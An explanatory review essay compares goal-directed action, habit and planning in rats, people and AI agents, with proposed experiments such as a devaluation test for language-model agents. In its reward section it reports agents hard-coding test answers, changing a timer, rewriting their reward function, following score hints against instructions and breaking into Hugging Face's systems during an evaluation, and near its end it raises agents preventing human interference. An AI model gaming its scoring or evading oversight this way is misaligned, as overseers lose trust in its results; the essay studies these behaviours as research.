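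In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues give stronger evidence for a working prediction error. They had Llama 3 70B play a small game in which two choices in a row led to a reward, and it learned within a single prompt which choices led to the most reward. The activity of one internal feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction error of a standard RL learner. Switching that feature off made the model play worse and less like the learner, while switching off an unrelated feature did not make its play less like the learner's.

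This signal did affect learning, so the comparison with dopamine is closer. However, the rewards were numbers in the prompt, and the instructions told the model to maximise them. The result shows how a model can pursue a reward when asked to, but not whether it wants the reward used in training. Demircan and colleagues also found similar error signals when the model was learning, without any reward, which item tended to follow which, so prediction errors are not specific to learning about reward.

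### Agents that exploit their scoring

Language-model agents often find unintended ways to score well. For example, an agent asked for a program that passes certain tests may write the expected answers into the program. Many people call this reward hacking and take it as evidence that the agent wants reward. Turner disagrees, because the agent may simply want to pass the tests. He thinks an agent that wanted reward for its own sake would also interfere with the reward signal when it could. In a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, researchers rewarded a model for increasingly serious ways of gaming its tasks, then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward function. The model rewrote the function in well under 1% of trials.

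The line between the two is not sharp. One agent that had to make a program run faster changed the timer instead. The timer was part of the task's scoring but not the training algorithm, so people can reasonably disagree about whether the agent interfered with the reward. We also can't rely on what a model writes in its reasoning. A model that writes "This should get a higher reward" might want reward, or it might loosely mean that the work will turn out well.

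*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) sets the two motives against each other more directly. The model gets instructions to give one kind of answer and a hint that another kind will score higher. During RL on capabilities, an OpenAI reasoning model followed the hint more and more often. Late in training, it sometimes did so even after being told that this would be misaligned or that people would review its reasoning. It responded to hints about a "score" or "grade" but not to hints about a "cost" or "loss", so it was not simply following every hint.

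The released version of o3 followed the hint less often. Later safety training may have weakened this tendency or taught the model to recognise when it was being tested. One of the researchers says nobody can yet tell whether the model wanted a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else.

A real incident in July 2026 raises the same problem. AI agents taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, more than to steal the answers. This makes it hard to dismiss an interest in scoring as a quirk of toy experiments, but it doesn't show why scoring mattered to the agents. Agents that wanted to complete the task, get a high score or keep their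 developers satisfied would all have reason to find out how the scoring worked.

### Separating reward from its usual causes

In ordinary training, finishing the job and getting a high score go together, so researchers cannot tell from an agent's record which it wants. Turner's definition of a reward optimiser suggests a test. Researchers would offer the agent a choice between a finished job that scores zero and an unfinished job that gets full marks. They would tell it they have no preference, so that neither choice counts as following an instruction.

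The researchers would also have to vary what happens to the score. An agent with some other goal might seek high scores during training only because it expects a low score to change that goal. In half of the trials, they would use the score to retrain the agent, and in the other half they would only record it.

| What the agent mainly wants | If the score will retrain it | If the score has no further effect |
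|---|---|---|
| A finished job | Probably finishes the job | Finishes the job |
| A high score | Takes the score | Takes the score |
| To protect some other goal | Takes the score | Has no reason to prefer the score |

The experiment works only if the agent believes what the researchers tell it. The model in the toy environment often reasoned that a threat of review was a bluff. Researchers could show the agent a record of earlier trials in which they had kept their word, and use probes to check what it expected to happen to the score. They should also repeat the choice across many kinds of work, since an agent might care about scores only in programming.

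An agent that took the score in every condition could still want either the number on the display or the training signal that changes its connections. Researchers could test this by letting it choose between a display that shows full marks while the training signal stays at zero and a display that shows zero while the signal is high. The nearest human equivalent is the difference between wanting a drug and wanting the dopamine, and evidence from addiction suggests that the agent is more likely to want the number on the display.

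## Do AI agents pass psychology's tests of goal-directed action?

An agent that prefers getting a top score to completing its task is acting for some outcome. But an agent can also repeat whatever behavior training rewarded, regardless of the result. Psychologists devised outcome devaluation to distinguish these two kinds of behavior in rats, and have found it harder to use on people.

### Habits are hard to produce in people

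In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had people press buttons to earn chocolate sweets and corn chips. One group trained for two short sessions in one day, and another for twelve sessions over three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer enjoyed it. In a test without food, the first group pressed less for the snack they were tired of, while the second group kept pressing for it.

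Others have struggled to repeat this, including Sanne de Wit and colleagues, who made the five failed attempts in *Shifting the balance between goals and habits*. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* cites failures by two other groups, then reports a success with a game that people played on their phones in daily life. Longer training made the players less sensitive to devaluation, but the more engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had trained more and earned more rewards.

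People may have many habits but override them whenever they are paying attention, as they usually are in an experiment. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour. The results are provisional, because the researchers excluded about half the participants in one version and 30% in another, and have not yet compared the task with other tests of habit. If attention hides people's habits, reasoning before each action could hide a language model's habits in the same way.

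### The two-step task

Psychologists also use a game called the two-step task to tell model-based from model-free control without devaluing anything. In one version, the player chooses between two magic carpets. The red carpet flies to the north mountain 70% of the time, but the wind takes it to the south mountain the other 30%. The green carpet does the reverse. At each mountain, the player picks one of two lamps, which may contain a coin. The chance of a coin in each lamp drifts slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

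Suppose the player takes the red carpet, the wind blows it south, and there is a coin in the lamp. Treat each mountain as having a single value, currently 0.5, and let the player correct values by a fifth of the error. A model-free player raises the value of the red carpet from 0.5 to 0.6 and takes it again. A model-based player raises the value of the south mountain to 0.6 and works out what each carpet is now worth:

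$$\text{red}=0.7\times0.5+0.3\times0.6=0.53,\qquad \text{green}=0.3\times0.5+0.7\times0.6=0.57.$$

It switches to the green carpet, which is more likely to go south. The table shows what each player becomes more likely to do after each kind of trip.

| Where the carpet went | Coin? | Model-free player | Model-based player |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual mountain | Yes | Repeats | Repeats |
| The usual mountain | No | Switches | Switches |
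| The other mountain | Yes | Repeats | Switches |
| The other mountain | No | Switches | Repeats |

Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the task in 2011, using abstract symbols instead of carpets. They found that people behaved like a mixture of the two players. A reward made people more likely to repeat their choice overall, but much less so after a rare transition. This study is the main source of the claim that people typically combine both kinds of control.

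Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare challenged that interpretation in 2020. When they gave people a story that explained every feature of the game, including the wind, the players' choices looked almost entirely model-based. They also showed that someone who plans with a mistaken model can look partly model-free. For example, a planner might learn more from usual trips than from unusual ones, perhaps because it dismisses the unusual ones as flukes. Finding a coin on a usual trip would then make the planner more inclined to repeat its choice than finding one on an unusual trip would make it inclined to switch. On average, a coin would make the planner more likely to repeat its choice, which researchers would count as model-free learning.

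The two-step task may not measure the same thing as devaluation tests. In the phone game, model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour, and model-based learning was associated with neither goal-directed nor habitual behaviour. That analysis was exploratory, but it is another reason to doubt the usual assumption that model-free control corresponds to habit.

### Planning from a model-free method

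In 2016 Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind used a model-free algorithm to train a network on many rounds of the two-step task. The network had a memory and received its own last action and reward as inputs. When the researchers froze its connections and let it play new rounds, it still adapted to where the rewards were. After a rare transition followed by a reward, it tended to switch its first choice, as a model-based player would. Training had set the connections so that the network could learn through changes in its activity. Developers therefore can't infer that a language model acts from habit just from the fact that they trained it with a model-free algorithm.

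The network may not have been planning either. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan pointed out in 2015 that a player could produce the model-based pattern by following a memorised rule, such as "after a coin in the south, take the green carpet". To distinguish the two, experimenters could tell a player that the wind had changed and the red carpet now usually goes south. A planner would immediately switch to the red carpet, while a player with only the rule would keep taking the green one.

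Language models have also played the game. In 2022, two of Centaur's developers reported that GPT-3 showed signs of model-based control in a text version. CogBench, a 2024 study, tested 35 language models on seven psychology experiments and found that larger models were more model-based, as were those trained on human feedback. Both studies used models far weaker than today's.

These tests also share a problem that gets worse as models improve. A language model was probably trained on descriptions of the two-step task and how people play it, so it could reproduce human results from that material. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes checking text-based experiments by asking other companies' models to predict the result from the materials alone. The paper applies this check to a study in which GPT-4 gave more anxious answers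 after being given accounts of traumatic events. Three other models predicted both the rise and its size for a human reader, so GPT-4's answers could not show whether it was in a state like anxiety or continuing the text as a reader of psychology would expect. The paper also reviews 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or produced similar states in them, and finds that none of those on text-trained models had ruled out the second explanation with a suitable test.

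### Does an agent use the abilities it has?

An agent can act for an outcome without trying very hard to get it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

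where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the agent's average score, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the score from choosing at random, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the score it would get by making full use of its abilities.

In one task, a model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a typical error of 10%, but the model could measure as often as it liked. The researchers separately tested how accurately it could estimate the height of one block, then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers 17 cm, and the model's own towers 16 cm, its score would be 0.5. A model that measured badly could still score 1 if its towers were as tall as its accuracy allowed.

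Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when it also had to work out which towers to build. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

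The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four of the main tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable. But it assesses only how models pursue the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to be brief, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. A model that was single-mindedly pursuing a hidden goal could also get a low score. The researchers left out models that reason at length, because these kept inventing the results of their own actions, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents.

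MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which scores a goal by how well it predicts an agent's moves, does not require a separate test of ability. Its formula compares those predictions with guessing:

$$\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p_\beta(a\mid s)-\log_2\tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here $a$ is the action the agent takes in state $s$, $n$ is the number of available actions, and $p_\beta$ gives the probabilities for an imaginary agent that pursues the goal with precision $\beta$. The researcher uses the $\beta$ that best predicts the agent's actions and adds up the result over all its decisions. If the goal is unknown, the researcher tries a list of candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

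Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on the left or right of a fork, and a mouse turns towards it 80% of the time. The mouse scores 0.28 bits, out of a maximum of one. It would score the full bit if it always turned towards the cheese, but also if it always turned away, since in both cases you could predict its turn from the cheese's location.

A score of 0.28 could mean that the mouse has a poor sense of smell or that it has only a mild interest in cheese. Everitt and colleagues' measure would distinguish the two. If the mouse's nose could guide it correctly only 80% of the time, it would be doing its best and would score (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1. If its nose were perfect, it would score (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Both measures depend on which goals the researcher thinks to propose, so they remain open to the objection that goal-directedness is relative to an observer.

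### A key with no door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined tests of behaviour with probes. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, a map made of text symbols and told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The model could see the whole map and chose one move at a time. The maps ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes.

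The model made more mistakes on larger maps and maps with more walls. But it did equally well when the researchers reflected or rotated a map, or swapped the start and the goal. This is evidence that the model wasn't relying on a simple habit such as heading right, which would have failed on a reflected map, much as the CoinRun agent failed when the coin moved.

The researchers then added a locked door and a key. When the door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. It made few bad moves on these maps, but 75% of them were towards the key. On other maps, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

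Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and did not always suppress this association. That is plausible, but the 75% is hard to interpret without a baseline, since perhaps half of all random moves would bring the model closer to the key. The researchers could have obtained a baseline by counting how often bad moves went towards the same square when it was empty.

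#### What the probes found

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model's mistakes came from a wrong picture of the map by training probes to read what was in each square from the network's internal activity. The better kind of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually located the model and the goal to within two squares but was worse at finding walls.

The researchers then worked out the best moves on these decoded maps. Of the moves that were wrong on the real map, 58% were right on the decoded one, which they take as evidence that many failures came from the model's imprecise internal picture of the map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. The overall results weaken this evidence. About 87% of all moves were right on the real map and 82.5% on the decoded one, so the model was evidently using information that the probe missed.

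Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterward, compared with 25% for guessing. But it predicted all of the next five moves correctly more often before the model reasoned than after. Even then, it was right only 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Reasoning seems to have made the model's next move easier to predict but its longer plan harder to predict.

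To check whether the model used this information, the researchers copied in activity from a run in which the goal or the model was in a different place. Copying it at a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but copying it at every layer always did. The probes show that the network contains information about the goal and coming moves, but not where the network uses that information to choose a move.

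#### Why this is not a devaluation test

A model that fetches the useless key resembles an overtrained rat that keeps pursuing an outcome after it has lost its value. However, the researchers didn't train the model to fetch keys and then make them worthless. They removed the door, so the model had to work out from the map that the key was useless. They explained in the prompt that keys open doors but didn't mention that this key had no use. A model that fetched it may have misread the map or taken the key as a precaution. The experiment also didn't compare brief and extended training, so it cannot show that repetition caused the detours.

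### When the task changes but the action does not

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) came closer to a devaluation test. They trained seven small models to imitate successful runs in three text worlds: a household, a science laboratory and an online shop. At various stages of training, they took a situation from a recorded run and replaced the task with one for which the recorded action was wrong. For example, they might change the requested item from blue to red and leave the product page the same. They counted how often the model still chose the recorded action. The table gives results for three of the models in the household world.

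| Model | Before training | After 20 updates | After 800 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 3.5% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 11.1% | 42.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0% | 14.0% | 55.0% |

The old action was more persistent at the end of training than at the start in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and world. The models also paid less attention to the words describing the task. In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples that began by restating the task. In one test, the model correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. This looks much like a habit, because the model had the right information and acted against it.

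Even so, replacing a task is different from devaluing an outcome. A new task asks the model to find another action, whereas devaluation only takes away the reason for the old one. Most of the training was also by imitation, so the models had never earned anything by their actions. (One model that Liu and colleagues trained by RL became more persistent too.)

Liu and colleagues also replaced the task with "xxxx" and allowed the models to ask what it was. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 Sol acted without asking in 81% of its responses in the household world, 37% in the laboratory and 95% in the shop. In the household, it acted without asking almost every time when its previous steps made the next one obvious, but only 29% of the time when they didn't. That could be habit, or a sensible guess about what the user wanted. Qwen3.5-Plus bought grey curtains after reasoning that it would not have selected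 grey unless the user had asked for it. An agent that infers its goal from its own past actions is thinking about goals, but it is likely to repeat its earlier mistakes.

Developers can reduce this insensitivity. Liu and colleagues penalized models during training for becoming too ready to give the same response when the task changed. This made Qwen3-8B less likely to persist with old actions and raised its average success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%.

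### A devaluation test for a language-model agent

No one seems to have published a devaluation test of a language-model agent. Schulz and Scheuber outline one to study compulsive behaviour, but have not run it. A version for AI safety could build on their outline as follows.

Researchers give an agent a simulated machine with two commands, which have made-up names so that the agent can't rely on what it has read. "Dax" produces blue tokens and "wug" produces green ones. The agent can exchange tokens of either colour at a counter for one point each. The researchers train identical copies of the agent by RL, some for 200 rounds and others for 20,000. By the end of training, all the copies use both commands about equally.

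The researchers then take away the machine and let each copy spend some tokens. The counter stops accepting blue tokens from a third of the copies and green tokens from another third, while nothing changes for the rest. The researchers then return the machine, and each copy issues 100 commands without seeing any tokens or points, just as the rats pressed the lever without getting food. A copy that acts for points should avoid the command whose tokens have become worthless.

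Telling the agent that blue tokens are worthless would be easier, but the agent might take this as an instruction to stop using dax. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) suggests a way to change an outcome's worth without words. Berg and Kaiser altered a model's internal activity to attach a good or bad state to one of two meaningless "zones", stopped altering it, and let the model choose between the zones. The hidden state affected the choice even when the text was identical. Researchers could attach a bad state to blue tokens in the same way.

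The researchers would also need to check what the agent knows. In an experiment by Claire Gillan and colleagues, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for outcomes that had become worthless, but they also knew less than other participants about which response produced which outcome. Their persistence might come from weak knowledge as well as strong habits. The researchers should question separate copies of the agent, so that asking doesn't affect the test, and should offer some copies a free choice of tokens. The table shows how they could interpret a heavily trained copy's behaviour after blue tokens lose their value.

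| Does it keep using dax? | Does it know that dax makes blue tokens, which the counter refuses? | Does it choose blue tokens when they are free? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | It acts for points |
| Yes, though briefly trained copies stop | Yes | No | It has a habit |
| Yes | No | Either | It is mistaken |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | It wants blue tokens for their own sake |

The first three explanations require different fixes, as they did for the agent that deleted its log. An agent that wants blue tokens for their own sake would be the hardest to control by changing its rewards, because it would keep collecting the tokens even when they earned nothing.

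A heavily trained copy that kept using dax might still be imitating what it had read about habits. Schulz and Scheuber suggest giving an untrained copy a written account of the training. If the untrained copy also keeps using dax, the experiment can't show that the training itself produced a habit. Researchers could also switch off the part of the network that links the situation directly to the command, if they can find it. An agent with a habit should then stop using dax, while one that doesn't know what dax produces should carry on. But it may not be possible to isolate that part in a large language model.

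Researchers should also vary how long the agent can reason before each command. A heavily trained agent might avoid dax when it has time to think but fall back on it when it must answer at once, much as people seem to show their habits when their attention lapses. Agents take many routine steps with little or no reasoning, so developers would need to test them at their working speed.

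## How brains and neural networks represent goals and plan

A rat and an AI agent could pass the same devaluation test by quite different means. To find out whether they work alike internally, researchers first try to read a goal or plan from each system's internal activity, which is called decoding. They then change that activity and check whether the behaviour changes to match. Decoding alone isn't enough, because a system can contain information that it doesn't use. The probes in the grid-world study, for example, left it unclear whether GPT-OSS-20B used the information they decoded.

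### Paths that run ahead of the rat

The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, contains place cells, each of which fires mostly when the animal is in a particular place. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded from between 103 and 250 hippocampal cells at once in four rats. The rats looked for liquid chocolate in a two-metre-square arena with 36 wells. The chocolate appeared alternately in a random well, which the rat had to search for, and in a "home" well, which changed only from day to day. On the first 19 trials of each day, every trip home began from a new place, so the rat couldn't be repeating a practised route.

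When a rat paused, its place cells often fired in rapid sequence, as if it were running across the arena. To decode such a sequence, researchers work out which place best explains each brief burst of activity. If all places are equally likely beforehand and the cells fire independently, the usual formula is

$$P(x\mid n)\propto\prod_i f_i(x)^{n_i}\,e^{-\tau f_i(x)}$$

where $f_i(x)$ is how often cell $i$ normally fires at place $x$, and $n_i$ is how many times it fired in a window of length $\tau$. Suppose a cell fires 20 times a second at the home well and twice a second elsewhere. If it fires once in 20 milliseconds, the home well becomes about seven times as likely as any other place.

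The decoded sequences lasted about a tenth of a second and covered between 40 cm and 2 m. Sequences that began away from the home well ended there more often than anywhere else. They also matched the route the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken, even on the first 19 trials. If the rat then went somewhere else, the sequences tended to match that route instead.

These sequences look like plans, and other experiments support this interpretation. *The content of hippocampal “replay”* reports that after rats had learned a task in a two-choice maze, their sequences just before a choice depicted the correct path more often than the wrong one. In *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals*, Wikenheiser and Redish (2015) found that sequences in moving rats reached further ahead when the rats were heading for a more distant goal.

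A place-cell sequence can predict a rat's route without directing it. *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory* notes that Pfeiffer and Foster's rats typically produced several sequences in different directions before setting off. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials*, sequences running ahead of the rats developed as the rats learned where the reward was, about as much on error trials as on correct ones. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* suggests that animals can find some new routes without these sequences, at least when the goal stays in one place.

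Pfeiffer and Foster cite experiments in which electrical stimulation disrupted such events and impaired one kind of memory. But disrupting every sequence cannot show that a particular sequence directs the journey that follows it. In 2020 Nick Robinson and colleagues used light to activate small numbers of place cells in mice, which biased the mice's behaviour in a spatial memory task. This shows that the cells influence behaviour. To show that a sequence works as a plan, researchers would have to replace a sequence that leads home with one that leads to another well, and see whether the rat goes there.

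### Is the goal separate from the plan?

A driver can look for a way around a closed road only if she remembers her destination separately from her route. Rats seem to keep track of their destinations in a similar way. In 2021 Raunak Basu and colleagues found that some cells in the rat orbitofrontal cortex, a region that also carries value signals, indicated the rat's destination before it set off and throughout the journey. At the start of a mistaken trip, the cells indicated the wrong destination. Briefly disrupting this activity as a rat set off caused navigational errors, so the activity evidently matters for reaching the goal.

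*Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* links goal signals in the front of the brain to activity in the hippocampus. It also reports that sequences of hippocampal activity in the three seconds before an animal moved differed depending on where it was going. The human hippocampus shows signs of representing goals too. In *Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation*, people moved through sequences of animals that shared either the first three or the last three. Hippocampal activity at different points in two sequences was more similar if the sequences ended the same way.

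In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Alex Turner and colleagues found a goal signal in an artificial neural network trained by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. Eleven of the network's channels (grids of numbers laid over the maze) tracked the cheese. The researchers could often make the agent head for a different square by changing these numbers, without retraining it. Their control was only partial, because the network held information about the cheese in several places and pursued more than one goal, depending on the maze. The edits show that a goal signal can affect a network's behaviour, but not that the network plans a route, since it might just react to the signal at each step.

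### Plans inside a puzzle-solving network

There is better evidence of planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by a model-free method. They trained probes to read, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction.

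The decoded moves formed paths from boxes to targets. The network extended these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes dropped a blocked route or assigned a box to a different target. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, its decoded plans predicted its later moves more accurately.

Bush and colleagues then built 200 levels in which the agent normally took a short path to the boxes but could have taken a long one. They changed the network's activity to mark the short path as one the agent would never use and to suggest the first step of the long one. The agent solved the level by the long path in 90–99% of attempts, depending on which layer they changed. Random changes of similar strength produced this result about 30% of the time. Changes meant to make the agent push a box the long way round worked less often, in 56–81% of attempts,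 but still more often than random ones.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan in a similar network without probes. For example, high activity in a "right" channel at a square meant that a box there would later move right. They identified 59 channels that held paths and eight others that mostly tracked the positions of targets, boxes and the agent.

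Changing the channels also steered the agent better than changing the activity their earlier probes had picked out. When they tried to change the agent's own movement, changing the channels worked 53% of the time, compared with 21% for the probe-based method. They explain that the probes had also relied on channels that were merely correlated with the plan, a mistake that a causal test can expose.

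The network therefore represents the targets separately from its paths. This is a modest result, because the targets are always visible on the board, whereas a rat has to remember which of 36 similar wells is home. Nobody showed that the network could use the same planning mechanism to pursue a different kind of goal, such as keeping boxes off the targets.

### How far ahead does the search go?

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a game to measure how far ahead people plan. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, each trying to get four in a row. The researchers fitted a computer model of search to each person's moves. Suppose the model gives one move a value of 2.3 and another 1.8. It explores the higher-valued move first and finds that the opponent's best reply would reduce that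 move's value to 0.3. The other move now has the higher value, so the model explores it next.

The model predicted about 41% of people's moves in games against each other, and the squares it searched resembled those that people looked at. It matched their choices best with a planning depth of four to six moves, though they probably planned the later moves only loosely. After five sessions of play, thirty people planned about one move further ahead. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the scale used for chess ratings, enough to score about 63% against their former selves. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features of the board. They also found that planning depth increased with practice among 1,000 people who played on their phones.

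The researchers inferred these depths from a model, so they checked them by limiting players to 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move. Planning depth increased with the time limit, as it should if it measures how far ahead people think, though the players didn't play any better. In unfamiliar games, people seem to search less deeply. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* contrasts their quick, shallow simulations with an expert model that searches about five moves ahead.

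A Sokoban network can represent much longer plans. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that a network's plan predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps in advance. This doesn't make its planning ten times as deep as a person's search in four-in-a-row, because many Sokoban steps just continue a push in a straight line and no opponent interferes.

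Extra time helps the network too. It sometimes moves in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more computation before it makes a move it can't undo. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) also got a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 one by strengthening the connections that extend its paths. They could do this because they knew how the network built its plans, and their success is stronger evidence for their account of its planning than being able to read the plans.

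### What cuts a search short?

People tend to stop searching when they reach something unpleasant. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, asked 46 people to plan sequences of two to eight moves between six boxes on a screen. Each move won or lost points. The best model of their choices gave each move the value

$$V=r+(1-k)\,V_{\text{next}}$$

where $r$ is the immediate gain or loss, $V_{\text{next}}$ is the value of the best continuation, and $k$ is the chance of ending the search there. Suppose one sequence loses 70 points and then wins 140, while another loses 20 and then wins 20. If $k$ is 0.6 after a large loss and 0.2 after a small one, the first sequence seems to be worth −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14 and the other −20 + 0.8 × 20 = −4. The person picks the second and gives up 70 points. (The values of $k$ are invented.)

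In 40 of the 46 people, the estimated chance of stopping the search was higher after a large loss than after other moves. Huys and colleagues gave different groups large losses of 70, 100 or 140 points. The 140-point group lost no points by ignoring what lay beyond the large loss, because an equally good route always avoided it. The other groups did lose points this way, but they were just as likely to stop searching. People also weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but this didn't explain why they stopped.

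Taufeeque and colleagues found that the Sokoban network abandons paths for a different reason. When a path runs into a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and removes its last few steps, so another path can take over. If two paths remain, the more active one suppresses the other. The network usually picks the shorter path because that path connects a box to a target sooner, even though the channels don't represent the small per-step penalty from training.

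People and the network both save effort by discarding options, but the network drops a plan because it can't work, while a person may ignore one because its first step is bad. Safety researchers therefore shouldn't assume that an AI will overlook a plan with a bad first step just because many people would.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models write one token at a time, but there is evidence that one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, plans rhymes in advance. In 2025 Anthropic researchers studied how it completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". The researchers had guessed that the model would write the line word by word without much forethought. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" and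 wrote different words leading up to it. When they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time.

*What's the plan?* (2026) used simpler methods on a wider range of models and also changed the rhymes the models wrote. But Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that a model's activity at the line break can contain information about the coming rhyme that the model doesn't use there. They studied Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break.

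Ma and Rui then took a line ending in a word such as "fright" and replaced the activity at its line break with activity from a line that called for a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, and five small components accounted for most of the effect. In the other models, it had almost no effect, but replacing the activity at the rhyming word itself changed the rhyme. These models apparently used the activity at "fright" to produce the rhyme instead of the information the probe could detect at the line break.

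Even Gemma's result shows only that the line break influences the sound of the rhyme. The model might choose the word itself later. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, counting a representation as a plan only if it causes both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. For example, a model that plans to write "accountant" should write "an" before it, not "a". Some models passed this simple test. In couplets, they often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead. Claude's "rabbit" features meet the standard, since suppressing them also changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

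Today's leading models are much more capable than any of these, and they do much of their planning in written reasoning. The rhyme experiments show that some language models can prepare for a word several words ahead without writing the plan down, but not that a model can hide a plan for a week's work in the same way.

### Does the goal survive an interruption?

An agent doing a long task has to keep its goal while it deals with other things. People are only moderately good at this. In 2014 Erik Altmann and colleagues found that interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people lost their place in a sequence of steps. They still knew what the task was, so they had kept the goal but lost part of the plan.

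The Sokoban network carries its plan from one step to the next. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored at the previous step, the share of levels the network solved fell by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by about 11%. The targets were still on the board, so the experiment tested the network's memory for its plan, not for its goal.

A language-model agent usually has its goal written in its instructions. In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues gave these agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones. The best agent kept almost perfectly to its original goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a tendency to copy patterns from earlier text as that text grew longer. Liu and colleagues' agents similarly inferred what to do from their own previous steps.

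Seth Herd, who spent more than 20 years working on models of how the brain makes decisions, compares these agents with human executive control, the ability to hold a goal in mind and organise other thinking around it. Besides following habits and comparing predicted outcomes, people can adopt an explicit goal, such as starting a business, and use it to work out smaller ones. Herd thinks a language-model agent does something similar when its program prompts it to plan how to reach a goal and then to carry out the steps one at a time. He warns that an agent that can invent subgoals might decide to prevent human interference as one of them. But he also sees an advantage, because developers could write the agent's main goal in ordinary language and include a commitment to accept correction.

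Herd's comparison describes the organisation of the whole system well, but is weaker on what happens inside the network, because the agent's program can keep the goal available by repeating its text, whereas a person has to remember it. An agent may also act against a goal that is still in its instructions, as Liu and colleagues' model did after restating its task correctly. Developers who want to rely on a written commitment to accept correction need to know that it still affects the agent's choices late in a long task.

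### What would show that the mechanisms match?

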